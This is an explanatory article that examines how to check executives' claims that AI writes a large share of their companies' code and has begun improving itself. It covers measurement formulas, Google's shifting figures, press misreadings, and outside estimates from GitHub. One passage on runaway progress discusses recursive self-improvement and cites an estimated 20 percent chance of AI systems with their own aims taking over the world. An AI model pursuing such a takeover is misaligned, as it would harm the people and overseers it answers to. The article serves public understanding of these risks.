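# Executive claims in 2024 and 2025 that AI writes most code and has begun improving itself: how to check them

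## What executives claimed, and the terms they used

Large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text, can write computer code, and programmers began using them for this in the early 2020s. In 2024 and 2025, the heads of several companies that build these models began to say what share of their companies' code the models wrote. Google's chief executive said a quarter, and later more than 30 percent. Microsoft's said 20 to 30 percent. The head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forecast 90 percent within months. By the summer of 2025, the heads of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Meta, which owns Facebook, were writing that AI had begun to improve itself in some early form.

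People have used these statements as evidence about whether programmers will keep their jobs, whether spending on AI is paying off, and whether AI progress is about to speed up. None of the speakers explained, when he made his claim, how his company had calculated the figure. This matters because a line of code passes through several stages before a customer runs it, and "AI writes X percent of our code" can refer to any of them.

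### From the editor to the product

Suppose a programmer has to fix a fault in the checkout page of a shopping site. She can open the file in an editor, a program for writing code, and type the fix herself. She can also use code completion, which suggests the next few characters or lines as she types, for her to accept with a keystroke or ignore. Or she can give the job to a coding agent, an AI system that plans and carries out a task over many steps. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, while she does something else.

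However new code is produced, at first only the engineer working on it uses it. To get it into the product, she opens a pull request (Google calls it a changelist), which is a proposed set of changes to the company's shared code. Automatic tests run on the changes, and a colleague reviews them and either approves them or asks for corrections. AI can review code too. APH Networks' *Microsoft CEO claims 30% of its new code is written by AI*, a repost of a PCWorld article, quotes Microsoft's chief executive on his company's code-review agents. After approval, the engineer merges the changes into the shared code base, which is stored in a repository, or "repo". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis from an AI safety nonprofit, treats code as merged once it is in a code base that other employees might use or that the company might deploy.

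So there are at least five places to count:

- in the editor, the characters or lines that programmers accept from the tool, against those they type;
- at the pull request, the proposals that an agent wrote in whole or in part;
- at the merge, AI's share of the lines that entered the code base in a given period;
- in the repository, AI's share of everything stored there, old and new;
- outside this path altogether, the scripts that somebody runs once and throws away.

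The choice of which code to count can affect AI's share more than any other factor, even when every figure is correct. Suppose a programmer merges 200 lines in a week, 100 of them written by an AI agent, and the agent also writes 800 lines of throwaway scripts for her. AI then wrote 50 percent of her merged code and 90 percent of all the code she used that week. If the 200 lines went into a repository that already held 100,000 human-written lines, AI's share of the repository is about 0.1 percent.

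### The statements

The exact words matter for the same reason, and press summaries often change them. In April 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent, gave a new figure for its code, which CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reported as a share of employees. That October, Anthropic's chief executive spoke of "many teams", which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reported as "most teams". The best source to quote is a transcript or the speaker's own page, where one exists.

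Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, made his claims to investors on earnings calls. Google (2024) published his prepared remarks from the October 2024 call, and he gave the later figure in reply to an analyst, as transcribed in Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also made a forecast on an earnings call in January 2025, which Fore (2025) reported for Fortune in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*.

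Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke in two on-stage interviews. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, published the transcript of the first as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The second was with Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, and Redwood Research transcribed the relevant exchange. Zuckerberg and Microsoft's Satya Nadella talked to each other at LlamaCon, a conference for developers who use Meta's Llama models. Meta's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella* (2025) gives the date. GeekWire (2025) covered the talk, and The Manila Times' *Meta & Microsoft CEOs discuss AI overtaking software creation* (2025) is a clip of it with a machine transcript.

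Two of the claims were in writing. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made one in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), a post on his personal blog. Zuckerberg made the other in *Personal Superintelligence*, a Meta open letter that he signed.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Kind | Setting and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2024 | Pichai | "more than a quarter of all new code at Google is generated by AI" | Present share | Earnings call, Google |
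| January 2025 | Zuckerberg | In 2025, an agent with the abilities of "a good mid-level engineer" | Forecast | Earnings call, Fore |
| 10 March 2025 | Amodei | "in three to six months—where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Forecast | Interview, Council on Foreign Relations |
| 24 April 2025 | Pichai | In "well over 30%" of checked-in code, people accepted AI suggestions | Present share | Earnings call, Alphabet |
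| 29 April 2025 | Nadella | "maybe 20, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today" | Present share | Conference talk, GeekWire |
| 29 April 2025 | Zuckerberg | Within a year, "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI" | Forecast | Conference talk, The Manila Times |
| 10 June 2025 | Altman | "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" | Self-improvement | Blog post, Altman |
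| 30 July 2025 | Zuckerberg | "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" | Self-improvement | Open letter, Meta |
| October 2025 | Amodei | Within Anthropic the 90 percent forecast "is absolutely true"; then, when Benioff asked, on many teams | Present share | Interview, Redwood Research |

The table contains three kinds of statement, and each needs its own check. A claim about the share of code AI writes now can in principle be checked against the company's repository and logs, but outsiders don't know which code the figure covers, over what period, or what makes a line count as AI's. A forecast can be checked when its deadline comes, if it has one and its terms are clear enough to apply. A claim of self-improvement is the hardest to check, because no share of code would settle it. Checking it requires finding out what the AI did in the making of the next AI, and how much sooner the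 next AI arrived because of it.

Speakers mix the kinds, sometimes in one breath. Amodei's October remark gave a present share in order to vindicate a forecast.

### Nadella's figure for Microsoft

The meaning of Microsoft's figure depends on whether Nadella said "and" or "in", which are easy to confuse in speech. In GeekWire's version of the answer, he put the share at 20 or 30 percent of the code in the repositories "and some of our projects". On that reading he made two claims, that software wrote this share of the code across the company and that it wrote some projects entirely. The Manila Times' transcript and The Verge's *Up to 30 percent of some Microsoft code is now written* both have "in some of our projects". That wording makes a single, much smaller claim, that software wrote 20 to 30 percent of the code within a set of projects Nadella did not name. The Verge added that it was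 unclear how Microsoft measured the share or how much code it covered.

Taken literally, Nadella's phrase "inside of our repos today" covers all the code in Microsoft's repositories, and the company has been writing software since 1975. If AI had lately been writing half of all new code, it would have written a quarter of a repository only if half of that repository dated from the short period since AI became so productive. That is possible for a young project but very hard to believe of Windows. So Nadella either meant new code, meant some young projects, or was speaking loosely, as his "maybe" and "probably" rather suggest. TechRadar's *A shockingly high amount of Microsoft code is now written by AI* reported him as adding that AI is better at writing new code than at modifying old code, which is consistent with his having meant young projects but doesn't establish it.

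Journalists chose among these readings without much comment. TechRadar reported the figure as nearly a third of the company's code, while PCWorld reported it as up to 30 percent of the company's new code. Nadella's statement supports only the claim that, in April 2025, AI had by his rough estimate written 20 to 30 percent of some body of Microsoft code. He very probably meant AI, since the question was about AI, but his phrase was "written by software", which could also cover the ordinary programs that programmers have long used to generate routine code from templates.

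### Zuckerberg's AI engineer

Zuckerberg had no comparable number for Meta at LlamaCon, as GeekWire noted, but he had made forecasts. In January he expected 2025 to be the year of an AI agent that could code and solve problems about as well as a good mid-level engineer, though according to Fore's report, the dramatic change might not come until the year after. The January forecast is difficult to check because "around a good mid-level engineer" doesn't specify a test that an agent could pass or fail.

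The April forecast looks better because it gives a share, half, and a deadline, the spring of 2026. It is less clear what the half refers to. The Manila Times' summary and TechRadar both took Zuckerberg to be talking about all of Meta's software. In the clip, though, he has just described Meta's main effort as building "an AI and a machine learning engineer" to advance the development of Llama, so half of "the development" most naturally means half of Llama's development. Development also includes more than code, such as deciding which experiments to run and how to interpret the results. Anyone scoring the forecast would have to settle both points first.

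Other chief executives expected far less. The day after Amodei forecast 90 percent, IBM's Arvind Krishna told an audience that he thought 20 to 30 percent was more accurate, Fore reported.

### Why a share of code interests people who study runaway progress

If Zuckerberg meant Llama, he was forecasting that AI would do half the work of making the next AI. That could lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI makes better AI, which is then better at making the next AI. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 458* that the term requires a system smart enough to develop its own successor. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, uses a much looser definition, in which AI systems help to train their successors. Any laboratory whose researchers use a coding assistant meets that definition. Altman chose the word "larval" with this difference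 in mind, and Fortune (2025) pointed out that he did not mean fully automated self-improvement.

A simple calculation shows what the loop adds to ordinary progress. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a model, and each model lets it build the next in 80 percent of the time the previous one took. The intervals are 12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on, so in theory the company could build any number of models within 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. If AI instead saved 20 percent only once, every later model would take 9.6 months. The company would stay faster but would not keep accelerating. No real company could follow the first series for long, because getting chips and electricity and running experiments all take time. Still, even a few rounds of the loop would bring much faster change than anyone has had to plan for.

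Such a loop would start inside a handful of companies, where outsiders cannot see it. Much of AI research consists of writing code to prepare data and to train and test models, so the share of that code written by AI is one of the few early signs the public might see. Redwood Research does not think it is a very good sign, because nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a gain in speed. But it considers some versions, such as AI's share of merged lines, worth tracking, because they have some predictive value and are easier to measure than the speed itself. People try to measure this because the stakes are high. Clark thinks the process would utterly transform the economy, and the Redwood analysis gives about a 20 percent chance that AI systems with aims of their own take over the world within ten years.

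### What the speakers stood to gain

Every one of these executives had a commercial reason to make AI sound productive. McKenna (2024), in *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, reported Pichai's first figure alongside complaints that technology companies were praising AI on earnings calls without showing tangible gains from their spending. By April 2025, Alphabet planned to invest about $75 billion that year, mostly in computing infrastructure, and was selling coding agents to other businesses. Microsoft also sells a coding assistant, and its quarterly results were due the day after Nadella spoke. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling their models. In his letter, Zuckerberg presented Meta as having the resources to build the massive infrastructure that superintelligence would need. Redwood Research observed that Amodei had an incentive to imply that his prediction had come true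 and that AI was progressing quickly.

The executives' commercial interest in AI doesn't make their claims false. They also have the data, and a motive to exaggerate is a poor guide to whether they exaggerated, or by how much. Krishna's company also sells AI to businesses, yet he gave the low number. Executives who attach a date to a forecast also risk embarrassment if they are wrong. Amodei told his audience in March that he might be wrong about AI's broader course, and that people might then laugh at him for ten years.

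That interest is a reason to ask for detail. Redwood Research puts little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, even on a question as simple as AI's share of Anthropic's code, but a good deal in specific claims that Anthropic makes in a system card, the technical document that a company publishes with a new model. Redwood asked Anthropic to give a number in such a document and to explain how it measured that number and what code it included.

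## How a company counts the code its AI writes

Google is the best case study because two of its engineers published the formula behind one of its figures. In June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk reported in *AI in software engineering at Google* that AI was completing 50 percent of the characters in the code that Google's programmers wrote. In October, Pichai told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. Google's tools are very unlikely to have become that much worse in four months, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things. Readers can use the published formula to calculate how much two honest counts of the same work can differ.

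### The formula of June 2024

The formula is for code completion:

AI-written share = accepted characters ÷ (typed characters + accepted characters)

Chandra and Tabachnyk noted that the denominator excludes copied and pasted characters. If a programmer types 600 characters and accepts 600 from the tool, the AI share is 50 percent, no matter how much she pastes.

They didn't explain this choice, but there is a reasonable case for it. Programmers often paste code, as when they move a function to another file or copy an existing test and change two lines. Pasted code isn't newly written, so we can learn little from it about whether people or AI are writing the new code. Chandra and Tabachnyk's team builds the tools, and they described the percentage of new characters written by AI as a rough measure of a tool's impact. For that purpose, it makes sense to compare the typing a tool saves with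 the typing that remains.

Pasted text still ends up in the product, though, so leaving it out of the count can raise or lower AI's share, depending on where the text came from. If a programmer asks a chatbot for a function in another window and pastes the answer into her file, AI wrote the whole function, but under the published wording none of it counts. (Google did have a feature that used AI to adapt pasted code to its new surroundings. It accounted for about 2 percent of code by the same kind of formula.)

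The formula also has no term for characters that a programmer accepts and soon deletes, or for code that she never merges. It is unclear where characters from older, non-AI autocomplete belong, since they are neither typed by hand nor suggested by AI.

None of this matters much when a company uses the measure internally. A team that applies the same rough measure every month can see whether programmers are getting more use out of its tool, and Chandra and Tabachnyk plotted the share over time using a single definition. The measure becomes misleading when someone reads the result as AI's share of the finished software.

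They also reported that programmers accepted 37 percent of the suggestions that stayed on the screen for more than 750 milliseconds while the programmer was not typing. Readers can easily mistake this acceptance rate for a share of code. The time limit excludes suggestions that disappear before anyone could read them. If the tool makes 200 suggestions, 100 of them stay up long enough, and the programmer accepts 37, her acceptance rate is 37 percent, although she accepted only 18.5 percent of all the suggestions.

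The acceptance rate doesn't tell us what share of the code AI writes. If those 37 suggestions contain 20 characters each, AI has supplied 740 characters. That is 50 percent of her code if she types another 740 herself, and 10 percent if she types 6,660. A company could even raise its acceptance rate while lowering AI's share, by showing only the suggestions to which its model assigns the highest confidence. Chandra and Tabachnyk's team set targets for the acceptance rate because every suggestion takes the programmer some time to review.

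### From half to a quarter

In the October remarks that Google published, Pichai described the code as "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers" and didn't mention the 50 percent. Google does not appear to have publicly reconciled the two figures since.

The best clue is Pichai's answer on Alphabet's April 2025 earnings call. In the company's transcript, he recalled the October figure as a share of "code that's checked in", which means merged code. If he was right, Google took the June measurement in the editor and the October one at the merge. Merged code includes pasted text, may include code generated by ordinary programs, and excludes suggestions that programmers accepted and then deleted. Each of these differences would lower AI's share, so the figure could have fallen from 50 percent to a little over 25 even if programmers used AI just as much as before.

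This is only a guess. Pichai was speaking from memory and hedged the number with "I think" and "like". The October figure might also have included engineers who work outside the editor that Chandra and Tabachnyk's team looks after. Google could easily clarify this.

### The same code, counted five ways

In an invented example, a programmer types 1,000 characters, accepts 1,000 from an AI tool and pastes 2,000 from elsewhere in the code base. She submits the work in four pull requests, three of which contain at least one accepted suggestion.

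| What the company counts | AI's part | Total | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed and accepted characters (the June 2024 formula) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| The same, plus pasted characters | 1,000 | 4,000 | 25% |
| All characters at the merge, if she first deletes 300 of the accepted ones | 700 | 3,700 | 18.9% |
| All characters at the merge, if she deletes nothing but an automated migration adds 4,000 AI characters | 5,000 | 8,000 | 62.5% |
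| Pull requests that contain any accepted suggestion | 3 | 4 | 75% |

The first two rows reproduce Google's June and October figures, but only because the example contains exactly as much pasted text as typed and accepted text combined. Nobody outside Google knows the real proportion of pasted text.

The migration in the fourth row is a change that a company makes throughout its code to move from an old way of doing something to a new one, for instance when a function gets a new name and thousands of files still use the old one. The edits are numerous and mostly routine, so they suit an AI system. In the example, the migration raises AI's share from 25 percent to 62.5 percent, although the programmer's own work stays the same. If the company also left out pasted text, the share would be 5,000 out of 6,000, or 83 percent.

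In the last row, a whole pull request counts toward AI's share if it contains a single accepted word. The share would still be 75 percent even if AI had written less than 1 percent of the characters. Counting by pull request can help a company see how widely its programmers have taken up a tool, but it is a very poor guide to how much the tool writes.

Which row to use depends on the question. The June 2024 formula is a decent measure of how much typing a completion tool saves. A count at the merge, after the deletions, better measures how much of Google's new software AI wrote, and most people who hear such a figure on an earnings call probably assume it was counted that way.

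### Google's figures after October 2024

Pichai gave the next figure, well over 30 percent, in April 2025. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, updated it twice in answers to analysts, in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) and *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). She raised the subject again, without a number, at a Morgan Stanley conference in March 2026 (transcript in Alphabet, 2026). In April 2026, Pichai (2026) put the share at 75 percent in *Cloud Next ‘26*. Neither executive gave a formula on any of these occasions, so their wording is the only evidence of what the figures measure.

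| Date | Share | Of what | How AI and people took part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 50% | Characters typed or accepted in the editor | Programmers accepted completions | Chandra and Tabachnyk |
| October 2024 | More than 25% | "all new code" | AI generated it; engineers reviewed and accepted it | Google |
| April 2025 | "well over 30%" | "code that's checked in" | It "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" | Alphabet |
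| October 2025 | "nearly half" | "all code" | AI generated it | Alphabet |
| February 2026 | About 50% | "our codes" | "coding agents" wrote it; engineers reviewed it | Alphabet |
| March 2026 | None given | "code" | AI generated it; engineers "validate or test it" | Alphabet |
| April 2026 | 75% | "all new code" | AI generated it; engineers approved it | Pichai |

The increase from October 2024 to April 2025 is the best documented. Pichai gave both numbers in the same answer and treated them as the same measure. He attributed the rise to people using coding suggestions, and separately described agents as something "early" that Google was working on. So accepted suggestions, rather than agents, probably account for most of the increase. That fits what the tools could do in June 2024, when Chandra and Tabachnyk saw only initial evidence that AI could carry a larger task from diagnosis to fix.

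In October 2025, Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, put the figure at nearly half. An analyst had asked where the company could still save money, and she gave the share of code as an example of AI making the business more productive. She left out the words "new" and "checked in", which had been part of the earlier claim. But she was probably using the same statistic, since she referred to Pichai's comments on earlier calls and was answering a question about costs. If so, AI's share rose by somewhat less than 20 percentage points in six months. She didn't say whether agents contributed to the increase.

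Her February answer is harder to interpret, but she most likely used "agents" loosely to mean AI tools in general. Taken literally, her answer meant that agents alone were writing about half of Google's code, and the completions programmers accepted would have put the total well above October's "nearly half". But in March she went back to saying code "generated by AI", and in April Pichai wrote that Google was "now shifting to truly agentic workflows", which would be odd if agents had been writing half its code for months. The literal reading is still possible, because Pichai's next sentence was about engineers directing "fully autonomous digital task forces". Google could have been shifting to those from agents that edited files under an engineer's supervision.

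Pichai presented the April 2026 figure of 75 percent as a rise from 50 percent the previous autumn, so he at least considers the two comparable. His wording is also close to that of October 2024. Together, these are fair evidence that all the figures from October 2024 onwards come from a single internal measure, and that executives paraphrased it from memory in between. The June 2024 figure is separate from this series.

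Even if the formula has stayed the same, it may now be counting different work. A programmer who accepts a suggested end to a line has usually decided what the line should do, whereas an agent that changes 40 files may have made hundreds of small decisions that nobody else considered. The formula counts characters the same way in both cases, even though the programmer using the agent has handed over far more of the job.

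Agents probably drove much of the last step, from 50 to 75 percent, because they can write code without a programmer typing alongside them. Completion works only while someone is typing in the editor, and to reach 75 percent under the June 2024 formula, a programmer would have to accept three characters for every one she typed. Pichai's coding examples also all involved agents. He said that agents and engineers together had finished one complex migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier, and that a team had used Antigravity, Google's platform for coding with agents, to turn an idea for a Mac app into a prototype in a few days. Migrations alone can raise the share a lot, as the fourth row of the example shows. But Google has published no breakdown between completion and agents, or between migrations and other work.

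Google hasn't published totals with the percentages either, so a rising share could mean that AI is adding to the code people write or replacing some of it. Suppose that in the autumn of 2025 people and AI each wrote 100 units of code a month. The share could have reached 75 percent because AI went from 100 units to 300 while people kept writing 100, doubling Google's total output. Or the total could have stayed at 200, with AI writing 150 units and people only 50, half of what they wrote before.

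Since April, Pichai has tended to talk about speed instead. A week after the 75 percent figure, Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, gave no share and said that engineers were building faster. In July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, again gave no share, but described a team working on Google's Chrome browser that was "on track" to finish a two-year job in three months by having models restructure the code. For the October 2026 call, Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reported that teams using a new Gemini model had shipped 35 percent more code with 30 percent fewer errors. These claims are closer to what people want to know than a share of code is, but they need definitions just as much. A reader would have to know what the teams' output was compared with and how Google counted the errors.

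### How the press read the April 2025 figure

Journalists turned Pichai's April 2025 sentence into three different statistics. CRN reported the share of employees who accept AI-suggested code. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) reported that AI had helped write more than 30 percent of all code at Google, and in the next sentence that developers accepted AI suggestions in nearly one in three code changes.

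A company can count the share of its engineers who accept AI code, the share of code changes that contain some, or the share of lines that AI wrote, and these figures can be very far apart. Suppose ten engineers each merge ten changes of equal length. Nine of them accept AI suggestions in half of their changes, and the suggestions make up a fifth of the lines in those changes. Then 90 percent of the engineers accept AI code, 45 percent of the changes contain some, and AI wrote 9 percent of the lines.

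Alphabet's transcript rules out the first statistic. Pichai said that "25% of code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions", and then that this number was "well over 30% now". The number is a percentage of code, but CRN seems to have applied it to the people accepting the suggestions. "All code at Google" is also too broad if it means everything the company has stored, because Pichai was updating a figure he originally gave for new code. Otherwise, Digital Watch's "with the help of AI" is a fair paraphrase, and arguably better than "written by AI", since Pichai said only "involves".

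That verb also makes the count by code changes harder to dismiss. Engineers check code in as changes, and all the code in a change could be said to "involve" AI if the programmer accepted a single suggestion. The June 2024 figure is evidence against this reading. If completion was supplying half of the characters that programmers typed or accepted, almost every change written in the editor should have contained at least one accepted suggestion. A count by changes should have come out far above 30 percent, unless most changes at Google never went through the editor. So Pichai was probably talking about an amount of code, although the transcript doesn't show which unit Google used.

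Digital Watch made two smaller errors. It wrote "nearly one out of every three", which implies an upper limit, whereas Pichai had said "well over" and given none. It also listed the arrival of agentic workflows as one reason for the high acceptance, but Pichai had credited coding suggestions and called the agentic work early. A reader who relied on the article would have concluded that agents were already writing a good part of Google's code in the spring of 2025.

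Press reports of other figures in the series had similar problems. The headline of Al-Sibai's 2024 article, *Google CEO Says 25 Percent of Its Code Is Now AI-Generated*, left out the word "new", which appeared in the quotation below it. Computer Weekly (2026) took Ashkenazi's February answer to suggest that Alphabet did not need to expand its workforce of software developers. She gave that reading some support by saying that AI helped the engineers do more "with the current footprint", but earlier on the same call she had said that Alphabet would continue to hire in areas such as AI and cloud computing.

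By April 2026, reporters were presenting Google's figures as a trend. *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* (The Decoder, 2026) listed 25, 50 and 75 percent, and *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) also included the 30 percent figure from 2025. For the reasons above, this trend may well be sound, but it looks so smooth partly because it starts in October 2024. Starting with Google's own figure from four months earlier gives 50, 25, 30, 50 and 75 percent, and the initial drop from 50 to 25 would need explaining.

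Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) also reported that Meta was aiming for similar levels by the middle of the year. According to Jacobs (2026), in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Meta's internal documents had some teams aiming for 65 percent of their engineers to use AI to write more than 75 percent of the code they commit (save to the repository). If that is the target Semafor meant, it combines a share of engineers with a share of code. If everyone on such a team committed the same amount of code and the remaining engineers used no AI, the team could meet the target with AI writing only about 49 percent of its code (0.65 × 0.75). Jacobs also reported an earlier Meta target, for agents to assist with 55 percent of the code changes in certain groups, and a figure from Snap of at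 least 65 percent of new code. The two Meta targets and Snap's figure are in three different units, and none of them can be compared directly with Google's 75 percent.

If a company sets its engineers a target for the share of code written by AI, they can meet it by letting the AI write longer code or by giving it edits they could have made faster themselves. The share then rises for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities.

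### What a company would have to disclose

Some people in the industry think the share is the wrong thing to ask about. Doug Seven, a co-founder of Amazon's coding assistant Q Developer, calls Google's 50 percent an input metric. In *The 50% Question*, he says he would rather know how long an idea takes to reach customers and whether defects are becoming rarer. He is surely right that the same 50 percent could describe programmers who have more time for hard problems or programmers who spend the time they saved reviewing and repairing what the AI wrote.

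Seven is nevertheless too generous to Google. He argues that few companies measure their programmers so thoroughly, so Google has almost certainly confirmed that the outcomes are good, or it would not be comfortable publishing the number. But thorough measurement gives a company many numbers to choose from, and an executive on an earnings call will naturally choose an impressive one. Google's thoroughness does show that the company could define its figure if it wanted to. Chandra and Tabachnyk described logs that record edits, pasting, code reviews and submissions to the repository, and they fitted their definitions into two footnotes.

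For anyone to check an AI-written share, the company would have to give:

- the unit, whether characters, lines or pull requests, and in the case of pull requests how much AI text is enough to count one;
- the point at which it counts, which could be when the programmer accepts the text, when she merges it, or some weeks later, when the weaker code has had time to disappear;
- what the denominator includes, especially pasted text, migrations, code that ordinary programs generate, tests and throwaway scripts;
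- the rule for mixed work, such as an AI-written function that a programmer has half rewritten, or a chatbot's answer that she pasted in;
- the tools it covers, with separate shares for completion and for agents, and whether its logs catch other companies' tools (The Decoder noted a report that some staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, may use Anthropic's Claude Code);
- the teams, the repositories and the dates;
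- the amounts of AI-written and human-written code behind the percentage;
- any change in these rules since the last figure, with the old figure recalculated under the new rules.

Chandra and Tabachnyk's post covers the unit, the stage at which code is counted, the kind of tool and part of the denominator. Pichai gave the scope of his 75 percent figure, "all new code at Google", and roughly indicated the stage of counting, since engineers had already approved the code. He gave no other details about the count.

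If a company fully disclosed how it counts AI-written code, an auditor with access to its private repository and logs could recompute the share. Outsiders could not, but they could check whether two figures measure the same thing before inferring a trend from them.

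## How to count AI-written code from outside a company

Outsiders can't see a company's editor logs, but programmers develop a lot of software in public, mostly on GitHub, a website that stores code with a record of every change. Researchers estimate AI's share of this code either by judging from the code itself who wrote it, or by counting the changes that an AI tool has signed. Judging from the code gave an estimate of 29 percent for one kind of American code at the end of 2024, while counting signatures gave only about 5 percent of all public changes in March 2026.

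### Judging the code itself

In *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), Daniotti and three co-authors trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in Python, a popular programming language. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. A function is a named block of code that does one job, such as working out the tax on an order.

Labeling functions as human-written or AI-written is the hard part, because nobody knows for certain who wrote a given function in 2024. The human-written examples include functions from 2018, before capable code-writing models were available. Because programming habits change, they also include later human-written functions from HumanEval, a family of problem sets for testing code models.

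Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) needed AI-written functions that did the same jobs as the human-written ones, because otherwise the classifier might have learned to tell tax code from sorting code. They had one language model describe each human function in English, including its input and output, and gave only that description to a second model, which wrote a new function from it. Using two models made the new function less likely to echo the old one. In the preprint, they reported using 4,000 human functions and three of OpenAI's GPT models to produce the AI versions.

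GraphCodeBERT, a language model trained on code, then converted each function into an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects the function's words, comments and how data moves between its variables. The classifier used these numbers to estimate the probability that AI wrote the function.

On functions it had not seen in training, the classifier reached a ROC AUC of 0.96, which is very good. This means it gives a randomly chosen AI-written function a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one 96 percent of the time. The share of functions it labels correctly can differ from 96 percent, because that also depends on where the researchers set the cut-off and how common AI code is.

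Daniotti's team applied the classifier to 5 million functions written from 2019 to 2024 by about 100,000 GitHub users in the United States and 60,000 in China, France, Germany, India and Russia. According to the preprint, the team counted a function only if a programmer had changed more than 80 percent of its lines at once. The resulting share therefore covers new and thoroughly rewritten functions but leaves out small repairs, which make up much of the work on older software.

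### How false positives distort the share

Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 functions. A classifier correctly flags 90 percent of the AI functions (90) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 900 human ones (45). It therefore counts 135 functions as AI-written, or 13.5 percent, when the true share is 10 percent. A third of the flagged functions are human-written, despite the classifier's low error rates, because there are nine times as many human functions as AI ones.

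With the same error rates, the distortion shrinks as the true share grows, and then reverses:

| True AI-written share | Share the classifier reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 73% |

A researcher who knows the error rates can undo this. Daniotti and colleagues used the standard correction:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

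In the example, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10, the correct share. But the researcher measured those rates on the test functions, and they may differ on GitHub. If the classifier flags 8 percent of human functions there, it flags 16.2 percent of all functions, and the correction lowers that only to about 13.2 percent.

This could happen if people's style has drifted towards AI's since 2018, perhaps because they read so much AI output. But drift probably isn't the main explanation for the results, because the American share jumped soon after the launches of GitHub's completion tool Copilot, of ChatGPT and of GPT-4-era models, whereas habits should change gradually. Drift also couldn't explain the large differences between countries if it were similar everywhere.

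Other errors lower the estimate. The classifier was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with chatbots, although retraining on the newer models' output helped. It was also trained on functions written entirely by a model. A yes-or-no label doesn't describe a ten-line function well if the programmer accepted three suggested lines and wrote the rest.

### The estimates for the end of 2024

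Daniotti's team estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of American users' Python functions at the end of 2024. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a press release from the team's institute, Complexity Science Hub, put the American share at about 5 percent in 2022 and listed other countries' shares at the end of 2024: 24 percent in France, 23 in Germany, 20 in India, 15 in Russia and 12 in China. The headline is too broad, since the team measured only functions in public Python projects.

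Among the Americans, people who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37 percent of their code, while the most experienced users used it for 27 percent. A company that quotes a single average for its engineers may be leaving out a similar gap.

The team also estimated what AI did to the number of commits, or saved sets of changes. They compared each programmer with herself in different quarters and removed the trends that affected everyone. Going from no AI to 29 percent went with 3.6 percent more commits, so a programmer who used to make 100 commits a quarter would make between 103 and 104. Senior programmers accounted for all of the gain, at 6.2 percent. For early-career programmers, who used AI more, the team found no statistically significant effect. (Some readers will have seen 30.1 percent and 2.4 percent instead of 29 and 3.6. Those are the preprint's figures, which the Science paper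 supersedes.)

The 3.6 percent could be too low, because the team's measure of each person's AI use is noisy. In the preprint, they averaged over sets of only eight functions. Even with a perfect classifier, a programmer who uses AI for a quarter of her functions would appear to use none in about one in ten sets (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). Such noise usually pulls an estimated effect towards zero, and the team's estimates rose substantially when they corrected for it.

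The estimate could also be too high. A programmer who starts an exciting new project may use more AI and make more commits, even if the AI didn't cause the extra commits. Daniotti and colleagues checked the years before AI coding tools, when anything the classifier flagged was a false positive, and found no significant link between flagged code and output. This suggests that false positives didn't inflate the estimate, but it can't rule out the new-project explanation, which applies only once people have AI to use. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledged that their design was not ideal for establishing causes.

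### Counting the marks that agents leave

The classifier data end before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Most public counts for the period since then rely on signatures, such as the line Claude Code adds to its commit messages naming Claude as a co-author. Claude Code adds this line by default, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), so its work is much easier to find than other agents'. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) searched for the line and collected 7.8 million commits by 185,517 people over 13 months.

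In February 2026, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) reported in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* that Claude Code accounted for about 4 percent of public GitHub commits. They were writing for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of the AI industry to investors, and expected Claude Code to account for more than 20 percent of daily commits by the end of 2026. Later that month, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, cited the same figure for GitHub commits without specifying that they were public.

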